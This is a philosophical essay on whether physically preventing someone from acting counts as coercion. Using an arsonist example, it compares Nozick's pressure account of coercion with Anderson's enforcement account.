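# Whether physically preventing an act counts as coercing the actor

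## The question and the distinctions it needs

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what another person does. Whether something counts as coercion matters because a patient's consent is invalid if coerced, a person who does damage under coercion usually gets less blame or none, and most writers on the subject think that coercing someone needs a justification. Hardly anyone disputes the standard example, the armed robber. But philosophers disagree about someone who makes no threat and instead makes it physically impossible for another person to do what he was about to do. Some consider this the plainest kind of coercion. Others hold that it only removes an option, which may be good or bad but is not coercion.

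A single case brings out the difference. A man sets out to burn down his neighbour's house while the family is asleep inside. A woman who sees him coming can stop him in any of five ways:

- *Threat*: she aims a gun at him and says that she will shoot if he lights the fire.
- *Barrier*: she locks the gate, and he cannot reach the house.
- *Hold*: she seizes his arms and does not let go.
- *Drug*: she gives him a sedative, and he falls asleep.
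- *Cell*: she confines him in a cell for a week.

Each of these five methods saves the family if it works. The threat works by getting the man to decide not to light the fire, because he would rather not die. The gate, the hold, the drug and the cell work without any decision from him. Suppose the woman has sworn never to coerce anybody. If coercion has to work through the other person's decision, her oath rules out only the threat. If physical prevention is also coercion, her oath rules out all five, and she can only plead with him.

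### Threats, offers and baselines

In his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if he does not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make him better off if he does. Both definitions compare the person's situation with another one, which philosophers call the baseline.

Scott Anderson's *Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies the comparison to a robber's demand, "your money or your life". The robber asserts two conditionals: if the victim keeps her valuables, he will harm her, and if she hands them over, he will not. The conditional to examine is the first, because she likes its outcome less. Ordinarily a person who keeps her valuables comes to no harm, so that outcome would leave her worse off, and the robber is making a threat. A travel salesman also asserts two conditionals: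 if the customer pays, she gets a holiday, and if she does not pay, she gets none. She likes the second outcome less, but it would leave her just as she was before he spoke, so he is making an offer. The wording doesn't determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer, since a pharmaceutical company selling a life-saving medicine could say "your money or your life" to a patient and be making an offer.

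The baseline is usually obvious. When the normal course of events differs from the morally required one, theorists have to choose between them, and the rights-based account of coercion is based on one of those choices.

The word "threat" also has a looser use. "I'm going to kill you" is a threat in ordinary English, but Anderson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* that it differs from "if you touch that, I'll slug you", which ties the harm to what the hearer does and is meant to influence him. Only the second, conditional kind matters for coercion. It includes a promise, since the hearer has to believe that he will escape the harm by complying. If the woman with the gun seemed certain to shoot whatever the man did, he would have no reason to put down the matches.

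The same procedure applies to the man's case. She will shoot if he lights the fire and won't if he doesn't. He likes the first outcome less, and people do not ordinarily get shot, so she is threatening him, at least if the baseline is what ordinarily happens. The procedure does not apply to the other four responses, such as locking the gate, because nobody has put a conditional proposal to the man. Any of the four could be made the content of a threat, as in "go home or I'll lock you up." But locking him up without a word is not a proposal, so a theory that begins by sorting proposals into threats and offers does not yet cover it.

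### Acting upon a person and making him act

Kiener divides coercion into two types. Physical coercion uses force, as when someone pushes another person to the floor or imprisons him, and the person coerced need not do anything himself. Volitional coercion usually uses a threat, and it puts a person in a situation where he must do a certain thing to avoid a harm the coercer would otherwise cause. The woman's threat, if it succeeds, falls under the volitional type, and her other four responses fall under the physical type.

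The term "physical coercion" should not decide the issue, though, because anyone who uses it has already counted a push and a prison as coercion, which some philosophers deny. A more neutral term is "direct force", which means acting on a person's body, or closing off the space in which it can move, without working through his choice. The first two parts of this definition follow the definition of physical force that Arash Abizadeh (2010) gives in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, as part of a dispute about border control. They cover gates and cells, which close off space. Kiener's description, on which physical coercion "determines a person's bodily movements", covers a push but not a gate or a cell, since a man can still pace up and down behind either.

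The economist Thomas Schelling draws nearly the same line in discussing war in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). He reserves "coercion" for threats and calls forcible action brute force, and he contrasts "fending off assault" with making someone afraid to assault. He observes that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies, while a threat of pain works only on a victim who can understand it and has something to lose, so it fails against an unmanned vehicle. Similarly, the woman's gate will stop the man even if he is too drunk to understand her, but threatening him with her gun will stop him only if he understands what she wants and does not want to die.

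Direct force and threats can look alike from outside. Schelling mentions the "come-along" holds of unarmed combat, which hurt a man while he resists and ease the pain while he walks. The captor has his hands on the man's body, but the man walks to jail himself to avoid the pain, so the hold works as a threat. The woman in the example uses direct force if she pins the man's arms, but if she twists one until he chooses to drop the matches, she is coercing him on any account on which threats can coerce.

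Jail also has two uses. Schelling notes that it can keep criminals out of mischief, in which case success means getting many of them behind bars, or deter them with the threat of confinement, in which case success means having to lock up very few. The cell in the example has the first use, because the woman confines the man to keep him from reaching the house, whatever other would-be arsonists think about it. Real prisons combine the two even for the inmate, since, as Anderson observes, both the walls and the penalties for attempted escape keep him there.

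### Means and aims

The difference between threats and direct force is a difference of means. Another difference concerns the aim. A person may want to make someone do a particular thing, or he may want to stop someone from doing a particular thing. Any combination is possible:

| | Making someone do a thing | Stopping someone from doing a thing |
|---|---|---|
| **By threat** | A robber says "your money or your life", and his victim hands over her purse. | The woman says that she will shoot, and the man leaves the fire unlit. |
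| **By direct force** | A policeman seizes a suspect's hand and presses his thumb to a scanner to unlock a telephone. | The woman locks the gate, holds the man's arms, drugs him or confines him. |

The question of whether physically preventing an act counts as coercing the actor concerns the bottom right-hand cell. Prevention here means causing a person, by physical means, not to do a certain act.

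The bottom left-hand cell is nearly empty in practice because direct force is poor at getting people to do things. Schelling remarks that force alone can drag a horse to water but cannot lead it there, still less make it drink; brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration. Even in the example of the thumb, the policeman does the unlocking, using the suspect's thumb. Anderson points out that force and threats are both well suited to stopping people, and that force is often the more decisive of the two. So the question of whether direct force can coerce is mostly about prevention.

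A legal code can use both direct force and threats to pursue the same aim. Abizadeh cites two sections of the Criminal Code of Canada that both serve to stop killings. One authorizes officers to use force when necessary to keep a person from killing or gravely injuring others. The other threatens anyone who commits murder with life imprisonment.

Writers often run the two distinctions together, partly because of the word "prevention". The political philosopher David Miller, in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), distinguishes coercion from prevention by aim and argues that prevention need not undermine a person's autonomy. José Jorge Mendoza's *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (2020) illustrates the distinction with two cases. If I put a gun to your head and make you give me your wallet, I coerce you. If I put a gun to your head and tell you not to touch my wallet,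 then on Miller's view I only prevent you, because you may still walk away and do anything else you like. I make the same threat to shoot in both cases. Miller's "prevention" therefore includes threats like that of the woman with the gun, in the top right-hand cell of the table, and not just physical barriers such as locked gates.

Miller himself does not judge by the aim alone. Mendoza quotes a later book in which he accepts that handcuffing migrants and putting them on planes, or forcing their boats to turn round, are "coercive measures". Putting migrants on planes fits his distinction, since it takes them to a particular place. Turning boats round is harder to classify, because it both stops people from landing and makes them go back. Many acts of prevention can be described in both ways. His judgement seems to depend partly on the use of force.

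Abizadeh finds a worse confusion of this sort in Friedrich Hayek, and accuses Miller of repeating it. Hayek began by reserving "coercion" for threats. He then argued that a general law against murder does not really coerce anyone, because a person can avoid the coercion by not committing murder, whereas a tax law demands a specific payment that no one can avoid. But the person who obeys the law against murder avoids only the policeman's force. To call this avoiding coercion, Hayek has to count direct force as coercion, which he began by excluding. And the threat has already worked on anyone who refrains because of it. Abizadeh's criticism holds whether or not direct force is coercion, since it concerns only a change of meaning halfway through an argument.

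Michael Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, uses the same two words to draw another contrast. For him, a coerced person acts, but acts unfreely, while a prevented person does not do the thing at all. A mugging victim, for example, is free to hand over his wallet, in that nothing stands in his way, but he does not hand it over freely. Garnett counts freezing as an action when a policeman shouts "freeze or I'll shoot", so he would say that the man who leaves the fire unlit at gunpoint has acted under coercion, where Miller would say that the woman had prevented him. Garnett also explains that people confuse coercion with prevention because a threat does, in one sense, prevent something. The mugger may leave his victim able to keep the wallet, and able to stay unhurt, but he has made it impossible for him to do both.

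### Blocking, disabling and containing

The four physical responses also differ from one another. Blocking an act puts an obstacle in the actor's way but leaves him otherwise as he was. Disabling someone takes away his ability to act, by removing his tools, holding his body or altering his mind. Containing someone confines him so that he cannot do a wide range of things for some time. Schelling lists similar measures among the things a strong country can do to an enemy without bargaining, such as "disarm and disable, confine, deny access".

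The locked gate blocks the man from burning this house. He keeps his matches, strength and wits, and he can still go home, go to a tavern or burn another house. The hold and the drug disable him, as would taking away his petrol. The hold may last only a minute, but during it he can do hardly anything with his arms. The drug shuts down his mind without affecting his limbs. The cell contains him, so for a week he cannot burn houses, go to work or see his children.

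Some of these differences are matters of degree. If the woman locks the gate when the man is already in a walled yard, she has shut him in, and by the second day nobody would call the gate a mere obstacle. Someone could hold that all four responses coerce, that none do, or that coercion begins somewhere between the gate and the cell.

### Coercion, wrongness and rules

People who argue about physical restraint easily confuse three questions: whether it is coercion, whether it is wrong, and whether a given rule forbids it. Almost everyone would approve of the woman seizing the man's arms, but she may still have coerced him, unless coercion is wrong by definition. Kiener compares a robber who says "give me the money or I will shoot" with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Many philosophers say that both speakers coerce but only the robber does wrong. Nor can we infer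 that an act is coercion because it is wrong. Locking a harmless stranger in a cellar is a serious wrong, and would be even if only threats counted as coercion.

Garnett argues in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* that the word "coercion" covers two overlapping concepts, one of a wrong people do to each other and one of something bad in a person's life. Anderson reports that, for Garnett, the bad thing is being subject to someone else's will, which is bad for a person whether or not anyone has wronged him.

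Deciding whether physical prevention is coercion does not settle what a rule forbids, because "coercion" may need to mean different things for different purposes. Kiener imagines someone who threatens to break a man's window unless the man kills another person. The threat may well be coercion in the sense of wrongful interference, but not in the sense that would excuse the killing, because a broken window is too small a harm. The legal theorist Mitchell Berman has concluded that there is no "single unified conception of coercion". Someone writing a rule has even more latitude than a theorist. They can forbid coercion but make an exception for the defence of others, or name locked doors and restraints in the text, so that the rule covers them whether or not they count as coercion.

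There are three main views on whether physical prevention is coercion. According to the pressure account, which most philosophers have followed since Robert Nozick's 1969 paper, coercion works by putting pressure on a person's choice, usually through a threat, so only the first of the woman's five responses coerces the man. According to the enforcement account, which Anderson defends in *Coercion as enforcement*, coercion is the use of superior power to constrain what another person can do, by force or by threat, so all five responses can coerce him. According to the rights-based account, also called a moralized account, an act is coercive only if it wrongs the person or threatens to, so the answer depends on whether the man has a right not to be stopped in that way.

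## The view that coercion works through choice, so prevention is not coercion

The pressure account models coercion on a robbery in which the victim compares losing her purse with losing her life and hands over the purse herself. Anderson (2010), who rejects the account, describes four features of it in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*. The coercer's main task is to communicate something. He succeeds because the coercee believes the threat and minds the threatened outcome. The threat changes the advantages and disadvantages of the coercee's options. Theorists identify an instance of coercion by pointing to a particular thing the coercee did or did not do because of the threat.

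Philosophers who accept the account disagree about whether force can be coercion. Michael Bayles and Martin Gunderson call some uses of force "occurrent coercion" and the use of threats "dispositional coercion", while Harry Frankfurt and Joel Feinberg separate physical from psychological compulsion. All four concentrate on threats. The stricter view is that direct force alone is never coercion. Nozick's definition leaves force out, H. J. McCloskey argued for leaving it out, and *Toward A Theory of Coercion* (Gorr 1986) defends an analysis on which the mere application of physical force does not coerce.

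### Nozick's conditions

Nozick started from a list of conditions proposed by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and revised it by looking for counterexamples. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university ethics handout, goes through the revisions. In one example, someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot. The hearer has noticed a loose rock overhead, takes the shout for a friendly warning about it and stands still. The speaker gets what he wanted but hasn't coerced anyone, because the hearer was only being careful. Nozick therefore required that the coerced person know about the threat. Another person might understand a threat but comply only because he would hate to upset the speaker. That isn't coercion either, so Nozick also required that the person act at least partly to avoid the threatened consequence.

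In one case, researchers stage hold-ups to study how people react. They will kill anyone who refuses to pay, but they do not care whether the victim pays. Nozick thought they coerce a victim who pays, so he could not require a coercer to want compliance. He required only that the coercer choose the threatened consequence partly because it makes noncompliance seem worse to the person threatened.

The revised list has seven conditions. The table applies them to the woman trying to stop the arsonist, first when she aims a gun at him and then when she locks the gate without a word.

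| Nozick's condition | The gun | The locked gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if he lights the fire. | Met: she says that she will shoot. | Not met: she says nothing. |
| 2. The threatened consequence makes lighting the fire a substantially less eligible choice for him. | Met: he can now burn the house only at the risk of his life. | Not met: she has threatened no consequence. |
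| 3. She chooses the consequence partly because it makes lighting the fire worse in his eyes. | Met: she wants him to fear the bullet. | Not met: the gate will stop him whatever he thinks of it. |
| 4. He does not light the fire. | Met. | Met. |
| 5. Part of his reason is to avoid the consequence, or make it less likely. | Met: he wants to live. | Not met: he still wants to light the fire and cannot reach the house. |
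| 6. He knows that she has threatened him. | Met. | Not met: there is no threat to know about. |
| 7. He would be worse off if he lit the fire and the consequence followed. | Met: he would be shot. | Not met: no consequence would follow. |

The gate meets only the fourth condition, which a thunderstorm would also have met. The hold, the drug and the cell also fail the other six conditions, if the woman uses them without threatening him.

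This result supports the view less than it seems to, because each of the six conditions mentions a threat or its consequence, so any act that involves no threat will fail them. The table shows that Nozick's definition excludes prevention, but a critic could answer that he defined only coercion by threat and that prevention is another kind. Defenders of the view need a reason to think that all coercion involves a threat.

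Nozick considered one case of announced prevention. A man tells his companion, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." The companion wants to be heard, so he sees no point in going on and stops talking. He chose to stop in response to a conditional announcement, but Nozick denied that this is coercion. If the companion had ignored the announcement, he would have lost nothing except the effort of speaking, so the case fails the seventh condition.

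The woman could make a similar announcement: "Come any closer and I'll lock the gate." If the man goes home because going on is now pointless, he has changed his plans because of what she said. By Nozick's reasoning she still has not coerced him, because only the prospect of harm coerces, and a locked gate would defeat his aim without leaving him worse off than staying at home. "Come any closer and I'll lock you up for a week" is different, because a week in a cell would harm him. So Nozick's definition excludes some announced obstacles as well as silent ones.

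Some cases fall between the gun and the gate. Suppose the woman has fixed spikes along the top of her neighbour's wall. The man could climb over, but he would cut himself badly, so he decides against it. Nozick briefly discusses people who arrange in advance for an act to have bad consequences. The handout suggests that it matters why they did so: if the woman put up the spikes to keep the man out, he can fairly say that she forced him to stay out. The spikes are as solid as the gate, but in that case they resemble the gun more, because the man stays out to avoid being cut and not because he cannot get in.

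### Coercion without unfreedom, and the reverse

A defender of this view can accept that the gate takes away some of the man's freedom. Nozick used two cases to show that coercion and unfreedom can each occur without the other. In one, a man is thinking of robbing a bank and doesn't know that he would be caught and punished. Nozick held that he is unfree to rob the bank, although nobody has coerced him. In the other, a man gives in to a bluff. The bluffer has coerced him into not acting, but he was free to act all along because the bluffer couldn't have carried out the threat.

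Both cases can be applied to the arsonist. If he stays at home that night with a cold and never learns that the woman has locked the gate, he is unfree to burn the house, but it would be odd to say that she coerced him into leaving it alone. If he drops his matches because she is pointing an empty gun at him, she has coerced him, even though he could have lit the fire and walked away unhurt. Anyone who thinks that coercion is simply the removal of options has to say that she did not coerce him with the empty gun.

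The bluff is the better of Nozick's two cases. The bank case depends on calling a man "unfree" to do something he is able to do but will suffer for afterwards. Someone could reply that he is free to rob the bank and unfree only to get away with it. Even if both cases succeed, some kinds of prevention could still be coercive. The cases show that making a person unfree isn't enough to coerce him, but the robber doesn't know what will happen to him, whereas a man rattling a locked gate knows that someone has shut him out.

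### Acting and being acted upon

In 1980, McCloskey gave a reason for not counting direct force as coercion. A coerced person acts, he argued, but under force "one does not act at all; rather one is acted upon" (quoted in Anderson). Things happen to the forced person, or happen by way of his body.

The difference matters because many writers have wanted a theory of coercion to help decide when people are responsible for what they do. Someone who gives in to a threat has acted, so we can ask whether his fear excuses what he did. That question doesn't arise for the suspect whose thumb the policeman pressed to the scanner, because he did not act.

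The same difference appears when someone is kept from acting. Suppose a lifeguard lets a swimmer drown because somebody on the beach has threatened to harm him if he goes into the water. He chose to stay on the sand, so we need to know how serious the threatened harm was. If somebody has instead tied him to his chair, he could not have gone in, so there is no choice to assess. Fear and physical restraint are different excuses, and someone who called both cases coercion would still have to distinguish them before judging the lifeguard. This is the best argument for separating coercion from physical prevention, at least where responsibility is at issue.

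McCloskey's wording suits some kinds of prevention better than others. If the woman pins the man's arms or drugs him, she acts upon his body. But when he comes to the locked gate, he still acts. He tries the latch, swears and walks home without burning anything. The argument can survive this if it is changed slightly to say that leaving the fire unlit is the man's decision at gunpoint but not at the gate.

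Even so, the argument shows only that physical prevention produces no coerced act. This means prevention is not coercion if every case of coercion must include a coerced act, but Anderson disputes that requirement. In his encyclopedia entry, he observes that a coercer who wants to enforce a decision may be equally happy if the other person cannot act at all.

A single episode can also involve both physical compulsion and coercion. Gorr thinks torturing a spy to make him talk characteristically does. It is natural to say that the torturer compels the spy to feel pain, since the spy has no choice about it. The prospect of more pain then coerces him into talking, which is still his own act.

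### Serving someone else's purpose

Friedrich Hayek's definition of coercion gives another reason to think that a threat affects a person in a way that a gate does not. He wrote that "coercion occurs when one man's actions are made to serve another man's will," and that they serve the other man's purpose instead of his own (quoted in a critical article from the Mises Institute). The robber's victim serves the robber's purpose by handing over her money. The man at the gate still pursues his own purposes, bad as they are, and may look for a ladder. The woman has blocked his plan without making him act for any purpose of hers.

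This account explains robbery and forced labour well, but it is awkward for threats that only stop people. After the man has put away his matches at gunpoint, he can go to the tavern, and his drinking there does not serve the woman's purposes. He serves her only by not burning the house, which the gate also achieves. If that omission is too slight to count as serving her purpose, then the gun does not coerce him either. Hayek moved towards this conclusion when he said that laws people can avoid breaking do not really coerce them.

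It is also unclear whether Hayek meant to exclude force from coercion. Abizadeh reads him as reserving the word for threats, but the Mises Institute's critic assumes that Hayek's coercion includes aggressive violence, and objects that it includes peaceful conduct as well. In another of Hayek's definitions, one person controls another's "environment or circumstances" so that he has to serve the controller's ends to avoid a greater evil. A cell controls a prisoner's environment almost completely, but if his captor wants nothing from him, he has no greater evil to avoid by serving the captor, so his confinement does not meet the definition. It would meet the definition if the captor offered to spare him a beating in return for work.

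Hayek's reason for objecting to coercion covers more cases than his definitions of it do. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* quotes him as saying that coercion is bad because it prevents a person from "using his mental powers to the full". Sedating someone prevents this more thoroughly than threatening them with a gun, so anyone who objects to threats for Hayek's reason should also object to sedation, whether or not they call it coercion.

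### Brute force and cooperation

Schelling also distinguishes threats from brute force by what the victim must do. Someone who makes a threat always wants the victim to do something, "even if only to stop or get out", while brute force needs no cooperation. As Schelling observes in *Arms and Influence*, force therefore works by being used, but the power to hurt works best when its holder keeps it in reserve. The woman's gate saves her family only if it is shut, but if she has to fire her gun, her threat has failed, even if the bullet saves them.

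Coercion also requires some overlap between what the two sides want. Schelling describes it as "finding a bargain" in which the victim would rather give in than suffer the harm, and the coercer cares more about getting his way than about inflicting it. For example, the arsonist would rather go home than die, and the woman would rather send him home than shoot him.

The same attack can coerce one person and merely frustrate another. When an army frightens enemy soldiers into running away, it coerces the soldiers, but Schelling describes their commanders, who have lost the use of their troops, as "frustrated but not coerced". Suppose the arsonist has an accomplice who is carrying the petrol, and the woman frightens the accomplice into going home. She has coerced the accomplice, but the arsonist, who now has no petrol, is in the same position as the commanders. On this view, a locked gate also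 frustrates the man outside it without coercing him.

Schelling's distinction between coercion and brute force works well for thinking about war, his purpose in drawing it, because a planner who confuses the two will misjudge what he needs and how he might fail. But it does not follow that "coercion" should exclude brute force in ethics, where the question is what people may do to one another. Military usage offers little support for excluding it either. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that "coercion" makes officers uneasy because it suggests blackmail and manipulation, and that they like "brute force" no better.

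### Subjection to a foreign will

Garnett's 2018 paper contains the most developed argument for separating coercion from prevention. He argues against the idea that coercion is bad for people because it closes off possibilities for action. He first describes a prisoner who has spent most of her life in jail and is terrified of leaving. During a riot, another inmate threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, so she does. He has coerced her, but she now has far more options than she would have had in prison. In a second case, a corrupt warden threatens to have a similar prisoner released at once unless she informs on the other inmates. The threat works because she is afraid of freedom.

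Garnett admits that these cases prove only that coercion need not reduce a person's options overall. The first prisoner still loses the option of staying safely in jail, and the second can no longer stay there without informing. He gives three arguments against the suggestion that every threat removes at least one option that matters and that this is what makes coercion bad.

The first is a variation on Nozick's bluff. A highwayman demands a traveller's money, and the frightened traveller pays. Nobody knows it, but if the traveller had refused, the highwayman would have collapsed from a heart attack. The threat was sincere, and the highwayman has coerced him. But the traveller could have kept his money without coming to harm, so the highwayman did not prevent him from keeping it. Garnett argues that even if the traveller's ignorance prevented him, no person did, because nobody else caused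 that ignorance.

The second argument concerns offers. A man in extreme poverty accepts a very low price for one of his kidneys because he sees no other way to get an income. Garnett thinks the buyer coerces the man, although the offer takes no option away. This argument is the least persuasive of the three, because many philosophers deny that offers can coerce. They give two reasons. One concerns wrongdoing, which Garnett says isn't the question here. The other is that offers add options, but he replies that this assumes what he is disputing.

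The third argument compares a traveller who pays a highwayman with one who says, "Go on, shoot me!" Assuming the highwayman means his threat, both travellers lost the option of keeping their money and staying unharmed when he made it. But he coerced only the one who paid, so the coercion can't consist in the loss of that option. Garnett thinks that something bad happens to a person who gives in, beyond being threatened, and that if we denied this we could not understand the appeal of defiance or the rallying cries of liberation movements.

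He calls this further bad subjection to a foreign will. When a threat brings it about, three things are true:

1. The coercee does something because he believes that it is his only way of avoiding an outcome that is bad enough to leave him "no choice".
2. The coercer has got him to do it, either by making that belief true or by getting him to hold it falsely.
3. The coercer's motives are not just the ones that move the coercee.

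A threat to pour someone's tea down the sink fails the first condition, because he can easily refuse. The third condition excludes cases of kindness. If you are in terrible pain and I give you a painkiller so that you will take it, I have made taking it your only way out of the pain. But we both want the pain to stop, so you are not serving a will foreign to yours. If I also want to try out a new drug on you, and you don't share that aim, then you are serving a foreign will to that extent.

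The threatened arsonist meets all three conditions. He leaves the fire unlit because he believes he will die if he lights it, the woman has made this true, and she did so to save a family he does not care about. When the locked gate stops him, he doesn't meet even the first condition, because avoiding something worse is not his reason for leaving the fire unlit.

The gate can still be coercive on Garnett's view, because the three conditions describe only one of three ways in which he says a person can subject someone to her will. She can also shape his preferences by manipulation or indoctrination, or "physically obstruct or compel" him in accordance with her will, for example by pushing him through a door. In a footnote, Garnett says that each of the three ways is sufficient for coercion, in the sense of something bad in a person's life. He also uses physical obstruction to explain the case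 of Nozick's researchers. They don't care whether their victim pays or dies, so neither choice would defy them. They want him to do one or the other, and they ensure this by physically preventing him from doing anything else. He could defy them only by escaping the situation, for instance by running away.

So Garnett gives the view that prevention is not coercion only half the support it needs. He shows that removing options is not what makes a threat coercive, since a fallen tree also removes options and coerces nobody. But he does not show that physically preventing someone from acting can never be coercion, and he appears to believe that it can be. Someone who accepts his arguments but denies that locking the gate is coercive has to explain why obstructing a man's will does not subject him to the will of the person obstructing him. Garnett analyses only subjection through threats and similar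 proposals, so he does not say how serious an obstruction would have to be to count as coercion. A week in a cell might be serious enough even if a single locked gate is not.

### The man chained to the wall

The hardest case for the view is a man whose captor chains him to a cellar wall while he is asleep and leaves without a word. The captor only wants him to stay there. Since the captor made no threat, Nozick's conditions imply that he has not coerced the man. But if the captor had left him unchained and said, "Leave this cellar and I'll kill you", and the man had stayed for that reason, the captor would have coerced him, even though the man would have spent the same amount of time in the cellar.

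Rivera (2014), in *Coercion and Captivity*, considers it an oversight that accounts like Nozick's count guards' threats against prisoners as coercive, but not the chains and walls. In her view, imprisonment coerces the will as well as confining the body, because it unavoidably shapes nearly every choice the captive makes. A prisoner generally eats, sleeps and washes when his guards allow it. Since resistance brings penalties, he learns to comply out of habit, and after a long sentence he may find it hard to make choices on his own.

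Defenders of the view can reply that the chained man suffers a wrong other than coercion. The captor has attacked him and taken away his liberty, which may be worse than many cases of coercion. Gorr's term "physical compulsion" describes what happened to the man without implying that he decided anything. Defenders can add that Rivera's examples mix two kinds of case. When a prisoner keeps quiet so that the guards will feed him, they are coercing him by an implicit threat, and the pressure account covers this. When he merely fails to walk through a wall, they have not got him to do anything. Defenders can answer the intuition that the chained man is obviously a victim of coercion by citing Gorr, who says that intuitions should guide an analysis of coercion without rigidly binding it.

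The reply answers the charge that the view makes light of chaining people up. It is also right about responsibility. If the chained man misses his daughter's wedding, his excuse is that he could not go, and no one needs to ask whether he gave in too easily. But the reply assumes that the man has been wronged. The arsonist whom the woman locks in a cell overnight may have no complaint against her, so it wouldn't help to say that he suffers a different wrong. A defender of the view would have to say, with Nozick's bank robber in mind, that she has made him unfree without coercing him.

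The reply is much weaker when "coercion" appears in a rule that is supposed to protect people from one another. The man under threat can still take the risk and walk out, while the chained man cannot. A rule that forbade the threat but permitted the chain would therefore fail to protect people from the captor who takes that choice away. Defenders can add a separate rule against confinement, but without one, a captor who had promised never to coerce anybody could keep his promise by chaining people instead of threatening them.

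## The view that physical prevention is a central form of coercion

Before 1969, most legal and political writers identified coercion with force, violence and threats of either, so they would have said that a captor who chained people up had broken a promise not to coerce them. In his encyclopedia entry, Anderson traces this understanding back to Aquinas, who counted dragging a man away by force as coercion. The evidence from earlier centuries is thin, though, because few writers explained what they meant by the word. Kant gave coercion a large part in his theory of law but said little about what it was, and Locke hardly used the term. Twentieth-century legal theorists were more explicit.

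### Coercion before Nozick

In *The Pure Theory of Law* (first published in 1934 and revised in 1960), Hans Kelsen argued that force distinguishes law from other social orders. Officials carry out what the law prescribes even against a person's will and, if he resists, "by physical force". Kelsen's examples of coercive acts include the detention of criminal suspects and of the insane, protective custody, the internment of people who might be enemies of the state, and the confiscation or destruction of property.

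None of these acts requires a threat. Police can hold a suspect who has refused nothing, and a government can intern a man who would willingly have obeyed any order. On the pressure account, nobody coerces either of them until a guard makes demands.

The items about property extend coercion to acts that don't touch a person's body. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Anderson suggests that one might count destroying property as coercion when the aim is to change or restrict what the owner can do. Under that limit, the woman would coerce the arsonist by pouring away his petrol, but not by breaking his windows out of spite.

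Christian Bay's account of coercion in *The Structure of Freedom* (1958) starts with physical restraint and then adds threats. Anderson quotes him as saying that we speak of coercion when someone forcibly restrains a person from doing what he wants, and also when the person can still do it but will be severely punished for it.

The most careful definition from the period is in *The Principles of Politics* (1966), by the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas. He was interested in how a state gets its decisions carried out when some people are determined to resist, so he defined force by what happens to a man however stubborn he is. On his definition, people use force on a man in either of two situations:

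- They do something to him, or to his surroundings, that he does not want and cannot prevent "in spite of all his efforts".
- They stop him, in spite of all his efforts, from doing something that he wants to do and could otherwise have done by himself.

They coerce him if they use force on him, or if the threat of force determines what he does.

The locked gate fits the second description because the man wants to burn the house, could have done it alone, and fails however hard he pulls at the latch. If he had needed his neighbour to carry the petrol, the neighbour would not have used force on him by refusing, because the man could not have burned the house by himself.

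Lucas's mention of efforts also implies that nobody has coerced the man who stays at home with a cold and never finds out about the gate, because he makes no effort for the gate to defeat. But if the woman slips a sedative into the man's beer, he falls asleep without resisting anything, so by the same reasoning she hasn't coerced him either. Lucas could say that she used force because the man would have failed however hard he tried, but so would the man with the cold.

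Lucas called imprisonment "the paradigm form of coercion", and he did not think it had to be a punishment to be coercive. He wrote that a prison would still frustrate people who wanted to obstruct a court's decision, even if nobody regarded imprisonment as a penalty.

Anderson, who collected these passages, defends the enforcement account and so has an interest in the result. But Kiener, who doesn't defend that account, also reports that legal writers and some political writers have objected to limiting coercion to threats. The passages show that McCloskey and Gorr were proposing a change when they excluded force, so they owed a reason for it. The passages don't show that the older usage was right. Kelsen and Lucas were writing about the state, and weren't trying to decide when a person is to blame for what he did under coercion, which is the question that later made threats so interesting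 to philosophers.

### Anderson's four questions

Anderson revived the older view in 2010, starting from Lucas. In his view, standard cases of coercion include grabbing, manacling and imprisoning a person to stop him from acting. He compares his enforcement account with the pressure account by asking the same four questions about each.

| Question | Pressure account | Enforcement account |
|---|---|---|
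| What does the coercer do? | He communicates a demand and a conditional threat. | He creates or draws on superior power and uses it to restrict what the coercee can do, either directly or by threatening to use it. |
| What relation between them makes coercion possible? | The coercee believes the threat and minds the threatened outcome. | The coercer is able and willing to use a power that the coercee cannot or will not use against him. |
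| What changes for the coercee? | Some of his options become more costly. | Some of his options disappear, or he finds it practically necessary to comply. |
| What counts as one instance? | A particular act that the coercee does, or leaves undone, because of the threat. | The coercer's use of his power, whether it affects many of the coercee's acts, one of them or none. |

Anderson has in mind the power to stop someone from doing most of the things he might want to do. Killing, serious injury, shackles and close confinement do this permanently or for a long time, while drugs, stun guns and rough handling do it temporarily. He also includes exile, withholding food, shelter or tools, and even shutting someone out of the banking system. The hold, the drug and the cell are therefore among his central cases. The gate is a less clear case because it closes off only one house and Anderson exempts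 some purely defensive measures.

Anderson also excludes power over a person that the person has brought on himself. If someone falls into a deep hole through his own carelessness, a passer-by with a rope has power over him, but Anderson does not regard this as the kind of power that coercers use. It would be if the passer-by had dug the hole and pushed him in. This exclusion does not change the verdict on the arsonist, because although he is to blame for attacking the house, he is not to blame for being weaker than the woman who stops him.

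Superior strength isn't enough for coercion without a willingness to use it. In Anderson's example, a large man and a small woman can deal with each other as equals so long as he gives her good reason to think he will not use his strength. If he shows that he might, his size affects everything that happens between them afterwards.

What counts as one instance of coercion matters particularly for physical prevention. If the woman locks the man up for a week, he does not burn the house, but he also does not go to work, see his children or do countless other things that might have occurred to him. A theorist who identifies coercion by the acts a person gives up could never list them all. Nozick noticed a similar problem with threats. He asked whether coercing someone into not doing one thing also coerces them into not doing another thing that depended on it, but he left the question open. For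 Anderson, the woman coerces the man by locking him up, and nobody has to list what he would otherwise have done.

This also allows Anderson to count long-standing laws as coercive. He observes that few people in Western countries smoke opium, but hardly anyone regularly considers it and decides against it for fear of the law. The option doesn't occur to most people there, and he thinks this is partly because the state has coercively prohibited it for so long.

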